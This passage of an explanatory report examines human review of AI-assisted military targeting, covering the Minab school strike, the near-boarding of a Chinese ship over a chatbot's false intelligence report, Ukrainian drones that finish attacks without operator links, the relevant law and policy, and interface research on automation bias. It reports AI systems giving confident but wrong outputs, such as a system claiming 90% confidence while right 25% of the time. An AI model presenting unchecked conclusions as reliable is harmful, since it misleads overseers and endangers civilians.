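| Reviewers catch every wrong identification | 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
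| Stricter limits cut bystander deaths to one per strike | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Perfect review saves 400 lives here, while the stricter limits save 2,000. Better identification would matter more if strikes already killed few bystanders.

Shereshevsky thinks the deeper danger of these systems is the number of lawful targets they can produce. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy fighters but do not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer than they lawfully could because they could not find or reach them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An officer could then approve every target correctly and the army would still cause far more destruction than before. Shereshevsky accepts that this argument is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether armies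 without these systems would have caused much less destruction. As a possible remedy, Shereshevsky and a co-author have considered allowing such strikes only against high-value targets.

### Iran: what the pace of strikes can show

The United States and Israel began a large-scale attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

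American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude model. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons.

Accounts differ on how many targets came from AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that fixed military sites probably came from a list people compiled over decades. Both accounts could be true if the software selected and ranked sites already on the list.

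Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. He added that, with AI, work that used to take hours or days could take seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

The pace of the strikes alone does not prove Feldstein right. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, while ten people working in parallel would have about 14 minutes. Staff also did not have to review the targets on the day of the strikes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that they had a matter of days to assess and approve them.

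| Reviewers | Time available | Average per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 | Four days of 12 hours each | 58 minutes |

Even with 58 minutes per target, the final decision could have been hurried. If five kinds of specialist each had to examine every target, each would have less than 12 minutes per target. A single commander approving all 1,000 targets in the same four days would have less than three minutes for each, however many analysts had worked on them. The Pentagon has not published how many people worked at each stage, so the public cannot calculate the actual review time.

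*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022, 20 people at an American army corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each team had 1,000 targets and one 12-hour day, the larger team could spend 24 hours of work on each target and the smaller one about 14 minutes. Much of the difference was probably time spent copying data between systems and doing other tasks that software can do safely. But some of the 2,000 people may also have noticed mistakes while copying data.

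The 20-second claim from Gaza is a different kind of evidence, because the officers were describing time they had actually spent. If the claim is accurate, each target got only a brief look, however many reviewers there were. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the death toll as more than 150, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times counted at least 168 dead. The building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a wall separating it from the compound went up sometime between 2013 and 2016.

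The missiles were almost certainly American. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

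The cause of the mistake is less certain, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public account comes mainly from officials who took part in the internal investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times also carried. Many other outlets have repeated that account, but their stories are not independent confirmation of it.

According to those officials, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, The Decoder reports, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all handled the target before the strike. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in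 the military classification remained high throughout.

Five reviews offer good protection when the reviewers judge independently. If each had even a 30% chance of noticing the error, the chance that at least one would notice it was 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). But if all five trusted the same outdated entry, the later reviews added almost nothing. More time would not have prevented this common-cause failure unless the reviewers had used it to consult another source.

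The school also had a website, and Albergotti suggests that an internet search could have prevented the strike. Searching for five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 83 hours, or a little over eight hours each for ten people. Such a search would miss civilian sites with no public presence, and some results would need further investigation, but the work would be small compared with planning the strikes.

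The most disputed point is whether automation bias contributed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials who said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an omission error by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. This is consistent with what the officials said, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the feature said it had already found some anomalies.

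Former military officials told Albergotti in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had compiled the target list and missed the signs of a school. They said people do a final review of each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and a reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. This process is weak because somebody has to suspect a change before anyone uses the tool that is best at finding changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison at Minab. Automation bias is also a human error, so it could still have contributed even if people were to blame.

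Staff had other chances to catch the mistake. Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is not known whether anyone did this check, though a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

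Planners had to hurry because they were ordered to launch an overwhelming opening attack, and negotiations had collapsed shortly beforehand, leaving them little time. But Maven helped make the order feasible by cutting hours of work on target lists to minutes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors.

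### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They called off the operation after finding that an analyst had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

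Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst used AI twice. The analyst first gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate.

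Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That fairly describes the analyst, who accepted wrong advice from a machine, but it fits the commanders much less well because they apparently did not know that a machine had produced the conclusion. They trusted a familiar kind of document. The Israeli personnel who were wary of machine recommendations in an experiment knew which ones came from a machine, and the same wariness would not have helped anyone who received this report.

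Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on their doubts about where information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its origins. The standard format made this worse, because a commander who believes that one official report in 100 is seriously wrong has less reason to check than one who knows that a chatbot produced the conclusion and nobody has verified it.

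The incident is evidence for human review, since people discovered the error and stopped the operation by examining how the report had come about instead of accepting its conclusion. But forces had already begun to move by then, and nobody has said publicly what prompted the check. It may have been a routine procedure, or one sceptical officer who happened to be on duty.

A single success also doesn't show how often such checks work, because nobody reports the cases in which officials act on a false report and never learn that it was false. One of CNN's sources said that this was not an isolated case. Officials also said that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

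Officials probably had a stronger reason to double-check this report than most targets, because boarding a Chinese ship could have started a conflict with China. The school at Minab was one entry among more than 1,000, and its reviewers thought it was a naval facility.

The account depends on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so readers have to take the sources' word that the report was "entirely false".

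### Ukraine: drones that finish the attack alone

Ukrainian officers, like the American reviewers, have a large volume of targets to check. An AI platform called Avengers analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds, according to The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which ones to use scarce ammunition on but, as with Iran, the time they have for each target depends on how many people are reviewing them.

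Approval works differently when the weapon can lose contact with its operator. Both sides jam radio signals heavily, and the link to a drone often fails as it nears its target. Designers have therefore added software that can complete the attack. Once the operator picks out a vehicle in the drone's video, the software tracks the vehicle's image with the onboard camera and steers towards it, even if the link drops.

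In this arrangement a person still chooses the particular target, but can no longer call off the attack afterwards. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. In that time a person can walk about 50 metres, far enough to come within range of the explosion. Being unable to call off the attack matters much less when the target is a tank in an empty field than when it is a lorry in a village street.

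Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said an operator makes the final decision to strike. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, one of the companies, said the reason was to protect civilians. He also said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

In at least one Ukrainian test, people decided where and when to attack but did not choose the individual victims. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that his team expected everyone in the selected area to die.

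| How the drone attacks | What a person decides | What no person decides |
|---|---|---|
| An operator steers it all the way | The object and the moment of impact | Nothing, as long as the link holds |
| An operator marks an object and the software completes the attack | The object | Whether to abort after the link drops |
| Operators send it to a place and the software selects an object there | The place, and perhaps the type of object | Which object to hit, and whether to abort |
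| A swarm searches an area | The area and the time | Each individual target |

The Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians, appears to belong in the third row. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the drone's wreckage and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI, with software that appeared to select its target by visual recognition. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone flew without a link to an operator.

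All of these findings come from the Ukrainian side, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed them. The accounts also differ on how far the operators chose the target. Outlook India reports that the software selected the specific object after the operators had sent the drone to the site. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, and so had selected a category of target.

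Both versions could be true if the operators specified a type of object and the software picked an example of it. If they loaded a picture or the exact position of these particular tanks, a person chose the target and the software only found it. A recovered computer can show that a drone could recognise propane tanks, but may not show how precisely the operators had described them.

In both versions, a person put civilians in danger by deciding to send an explosive drone to a petrol station. With the link gone, nobody could look at the scene when the drone arrived and call off the attack. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering. If that is right, more accurate recognition would not have saved the people who died, because the software had not mistaken them for something else. An operator with working video might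 have steered around the building or noticed the people, but one who was willing to attack a petrol station might also have carried on.

Recognition errors are still a serious risk for weapons of this kind. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions. Newer software may do much better, but when a drone acts on its own confidence score, no person checks whether that score is justified.

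Jamming also makes such errors hard to discover. When a drone sends back no video and destroys itself on impact, its operators may never learn what it recognised or whom it hit, so they cannot tell whether the software needs correcting before they launch another.

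## What do law and military policy require of the human check?

The legal duty to verify a target is the same for an officer who approves it after a 20-second look and an operator who launches a drone that will lose its link. The law does not specify how they must verify it. Most lawyers and governments do not read the law as requiring a person to confirm every shot, and current American policy does not require that either.

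### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places a duty on anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one. They must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but lawyers generally regard the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined.

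Britain's military manual applies the duty to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. The duty would probably also apply to an operator who is free to refuse a request for approval.

Sari, a law professor at Exeter, divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target
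- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target
- confirming that the particular object the weapon is about to hit is the one that passed the earlier tests

The duty under Article 57 concerns the effort attackers make to verify a target, not whether they turn out to be right. In the 1970s, the states negotiating the treaty rejected a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were lawful, because no army could guarantee it. Killing civilians by mistake therefore does not automatically breach Article 57, but an attacker who acts on mere suspicion may breach it even if the target turns out to be lawful.

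What is feasible depends on circumstances such as the danger to troops who would have to collect more information and the other demands on surveillance aircraft. A very short review is easier to justify when missiles are coming in than in a campaign whose pace the attackers chose.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari collects several standards:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
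| The ICRC's commentary on the treaty | Even slight doubt means the attacker must seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, and not mere speculation |

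The choice of threshold matters a great deal over a long campaign. If an army attacked 100 objects that each had a 60% chance of being a lawful target, every attack would pass Norway's test, but about 40 would hit something that was not a lawful target. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the acceptable level of doubt depends on how much the attack would achieve and how much harm an error would do.

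The duty to verify a target continues after it is put on an approved list. The British manual tells commanders to keep reviewing their lists because a target's status can change. For example, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit moves out. Denmark's manual says verification should preferably draw on several independent types of information. Before the Minab school strike, five reviewers reportedly all trusted the same old database entry, which would be poor verification by either standard.

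### When the weapon selects the target

An operator who fires a missile at a particular radar can verify that radar before launch, but an operator who sends out a weapon to find its own targets can approve only a category, such as mobile rocket launchers. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify when activating such a weapon, because there is no particular object to verify yet.

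Weapons differ in how much of the verification they take over from people. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area and searches for radar signals. Before launch, its operators decide that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The drone then detects a signal, compares it with the library and dives if it matches. Sari considers the drone's share of the verification modest because the signal it looks for is what defines the target.

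Sari's other example is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. In normal use, the operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks the ones it finds and tracks one until impact. Its software would rely on visual features typical of these vehicles. These features are only a proxy for what makes a vehicle a lawful target, and a civilian crane with a long boom might share some of them.

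Attackers must also not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Nobody can judge this until the weapon has found a target, because the judgment depends on what the weapon will hit and who is nearby. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its sensor data back to a person, which slows the attack and needs a communications link. It could make the judgment itself, which current AI cannot do well enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes it much less useful.

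### Does the law require a person to confirm?

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law requires attackers to use discretion, which machines do not have. Richard Moyes has argued that a person must apply legal judgement to each specific military objective at the time of the attack.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements. It expects the person activating the weapon to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, but it does not require someone to confirm every shot. This assessment is realistic only if the mission is narrow, which is why the ICRC wants limits on target types, area and duration.

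Sari thinks the law requires adequate verification, whether a person or a machine does it. Article 57 places the duty on people but doesn't restrict the tools they use to fulfil it. One objection is that the treaty requires attackers to treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt, and doubt seems to require a human mind. Sari replies that a machine applies this rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set threshold. Whether that threshold is strict enough is a separate question.

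Sari also argues that if only people may make legal judgements, and one of those judgements concerns the particular object that the weapon finds after launch, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not believe that. This is a good argument against the claim that a machine may never make any part of a legal assessment. It is weaker against the ICRC's practical proposals, because a machine on a mission restricted to enemy radars has to do little more than recognise them. Sari and the ICRC differ much more over a weapon like the imagined SPICE-250.

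In Sari's view, the duty to do everything feasible requires commanders to involve a person who could verify a target more reliably than the machine, if the delay would be acceptable. The duty does not require this if the delay would destroy the military advantage and the machine is reliable enough. Whether the law requires a human check therefore depends partly on evidence about how people perform. An operator who repeats the machine's label, as people with automation bias tend to do, adds nothing to verification, but one who can consult a separate source may be legally necessary.

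### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch by deciding where to send the weapon, what it may attack and for how long.

The directive sets out how the armed forces may develop and field autonomous weapons. It cannot sensibly mean that a person must approve every shot, because that would rule these weapons out. Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt, such as those protecting a ship from a missile attack that leaves too little time to respond.

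The directive is more demanding about testing, requiring weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Its nearest equivalent to a confirmation step during a mission is a rule that a weapon must end the engagement or seek an operator's input if it cannot stay within its commander's limits. The weapon can satisfy that rule by stopping, without asking the operator.

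In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

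This is a forecast and does not by itself authorise any weapon. Its wording is also loose, because initiating an action is different from approving it. Software that proposes a strike and waits for consent has arguably initiated an action, but a person is still in the loop. If monitoring means only that someone can intervene, the person is on the loop.

The same doctrine tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official did not say which decisions are critical.

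The White House's June 2026 memorandum was mainly meant to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces and national security agencies, according to Weaver (2026) in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. It also ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* notes that the Pentagon had not released a revised version by late September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

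Congress could write some of these rules into law. Under the Senate's Human Authority in Lethal Operations bill, a weapon that lost its communications could not select new targets, which the directive allows within the commander's limits. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on its own, but it would need Congress to repeal a statute.

### How far the Pentagon follows its own guidance

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI. The GAO surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether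 anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

Without monitoring, the armed forces would have trouble finding out whether operators reject bad recommendations or approve everything. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, which is partly good news because it means the teams had checked for them. Ten selected projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

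The office responsible for the guidance had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and give the council a written charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed to both, but officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

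### Britain's flexible standard

British policy also depends on a phrase that is open to interpretation. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it opposed weapons that would operate without meaningful and "context-appropriate" human involvement. The following year, a House of Lords committee called for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly when it selects and attacks targets.

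Under the ministry's wording, ministers could relax human selection of targets without formally changing policy, by arguing that a different context calls for less human involvement. Less involvement is easy to accept for a ship's defences against missiles, but much harder to accept for a drone looking for vehicles in a town. British commanders would still have to verify their targets under Article 57, because the United Kingdom has joined the treaty.

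Britain has also avoided committing itself to new law. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate welcomed the latest UN text and asked for further work based on existing humanitarian law, but did not call for a treaty, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### The UN negotiations

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. One version of the group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have had states take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

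The draft named the problem, which was unusual for a draft of this kind, but the provision was weak. It used "should", listed no measures and set no test of success, so a state could have claimed to comply after a minor change to its training. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *Box IV* (2026), wanted negotiators to make that part of the draft binding.

The same draft called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", especially about the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Sari points out that this could mean a person must make the assessment, or only that a person must be responsible for it. By June 2026 the draft also stated that human judgement and control did not imply constant direct control.

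The experts adopted their final report in the early hours of 5 September. According to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which summarises the same Post report, says the requirement covered only "certain" targets. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. Its account does not establish whether the deleted provision was the human legal assessment from the earlier draft or a later addition.

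Other changes are better documented. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. The text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch does not list automation bias among the deletions, so the provision on it may have survived.

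The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the lack of human intervention. Sari notes that some delegations worry a person who merely rubber-stamps the machine's choices could take a weapon outside the definition. A poor confirmation step would then exempt the weapon from the rules meant to ensure human control. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair gave a partial answer on the last day, saying that what matters is what a system is capable of doing. By that test, a battery with an automatic mode would seem to count as autonomous even if its crew normally approves each shot. The answer is only partial because a weapon that always waits for an operator's click might still fall outside the definition, even if the operator clicks carelessly.

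Governments also disagreed about how much control to require. Türkiye put on record that the text should not require constant direct human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. It also said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

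The treaty's member states met again for a five-day Review Conference, which ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. The conference decides by consensus, so that majority could not outvote the states that objected.

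### Fewer approvals or more?

The first military argument for fewer approvals is that delay can kill people, because a missile may arrive before the operator has answered a prompt. An enemy that knows every attack needs approval can also stop a force from attacking by jamming the links that carry it, and may not accept the same restriction itself. People also make mistakes, and tired or frightened crews have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft. Russia argued in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI might catch errors that people miss, for example by checking targets against public maps. On this view, an approval given out of habit takes time and adds no protection, so commanders should use their judgement to set limits before launch.

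The humanitarian case for more approvals is that those limits cannot cover every situation a weapon will meet. A person looking at the target may notice children, a surrender or a building whose use has changed. Nobody yet knows how to program a weapon to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage reliably. A faulty recognition program can also repeat the same mistake in every weapon that carries it before anyone finds out. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office has raised concerns about who would be accountable and warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons too. On this view, reviewers who approve carelessly should be given more time and better information, because removing them would also remove the last person who could refuse.

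The two sides are closer on defence against missiles than this suggests. The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, which would allow a ship to shoot down an incoming missile automatically. An automatic attack on a lorry near a town is harder to judge. If the army would only lose a chance to attack by waiting for approval, the humanitarian argument seems stronger. But if the lorry is carrying rockets and the link is jammed, holding fire may allow its crew to launch them at another town.

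## Which design and training changes improve the human check?

Armed forces can change the screen, the staffing or the training to help reviewers catch more wrong recommendations, but a change is worth making only if it does this without leading them to reject too many correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people judge when to follow AI advice. Twenty of them used novices, so it is hard to predict how much any of these changes would help a missile crew.

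### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who must answer before they see the machine's answer have to look at the evidence, and they can then compare their answer with the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface so that people think before they accept advice.

In the founding experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

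| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing undid only part of the harm, since people with no AI did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have reduced accuracy when the advice was right. The rounded averages imply that accuracy in those cases was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing made people rely less on correct advice.

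On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the machine is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the machine is right. If all errors are equally bad, forcing is worthwhile only when the machine is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, forcing is worthwhile only if each error it prevents is more than about 26 times as bad as each error it causes. That could easily be true of a strike on a building that may be a school, but probably not of a shot at an incoming drone over open sea.

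Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found that answering before seeing AI advice improved accuracy when the advice was wrong and did not clearly reduce it when the advice was right. Trainee teachers in China chose a response to each of 12 classroom situations and a reason for it, with AI advice that was deliberately wrong in six. When the advice was wrong, those who answered before seeing it got 53.5% right, against 37.3% for those who saw it first. When the advice was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. That difference could be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy. The advice was wrong half the time, and a long run of good advice might weaken the effect.

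In *From Tool to Teammate*, however, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, not a significant difference. This doesn't contradict Yan, because the trial measured overall scores and Yan's benefit appeared only when the advice was wrong. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in psychiatric assessments of violence risk, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

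Forced pauses may work best when the system uses them selectively. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), they reduced over-reliance when people's trust in the AI was high. Showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not make people rely on the AI more appropriately.

It is also difficult for an analyst to judge a target before seeing the software's assessment when the software is what finds the target. An analyst can't form an opinion about one vehicle among thousands until the software points it out. The display could mark the vehicle's position but hide the label and confidence score until the analyst has recorded a view. This would keep the analyst's judgment partly independent, though the analyst would still know that the software had picked out the vehicle.

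### Why explanations need caution

An explanation can make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at telling whether it is right. In a hypothetical example, adding an explanation raises reviewers' acceptance of correct recommendations from 80% to 90%, and of wrong ones from 40% to 60%. The reviewers now let through 50% more wrong recommendations than before.

The format of an AI's advice affects the human check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked alone, and the others received help from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning.

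Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. The list of alternative diagnoses had no clear benefit, although doctors traditionally use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too soon. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. They followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases when it was given alone, and in 30% when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

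However, GPT-4 was itself more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases in which its accuracy was the same in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists were also about as likely to follow a diagnosis with a wrong explanation as one with a correct explanation, which suggests that many were not checking the reasoning closely.

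Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

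For a targeting screen, this favours showing the original image and the source and age of each piece of information, rather than a paragraph arguing that the target is valid. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment also judged recommendations more thoughtfully when the system showed the basis for them.

Staff who reviewed the school at Minab needed to know when someone had last observed how the building was being used, and that every review since then had relied on the same entry. They reviewed the school several times, so a "last reviewed" date would have made the old entry look recent.

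More information also takes longer to read. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system make the operator's job more complex, which can weaken human control.

### Stating how reliable the machine is now

An average accuracy figure can mislead an operator badly. The accuracy of the Pentagon's Maven software, for example, fell by more than half in conditions such as bad weather, so operators need the lower figure in those conditions. Operators also need to know when equipment is malfunctioning. The new shift on the USS Gettysburg needed a plain notice that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning and that a missing reply was not evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

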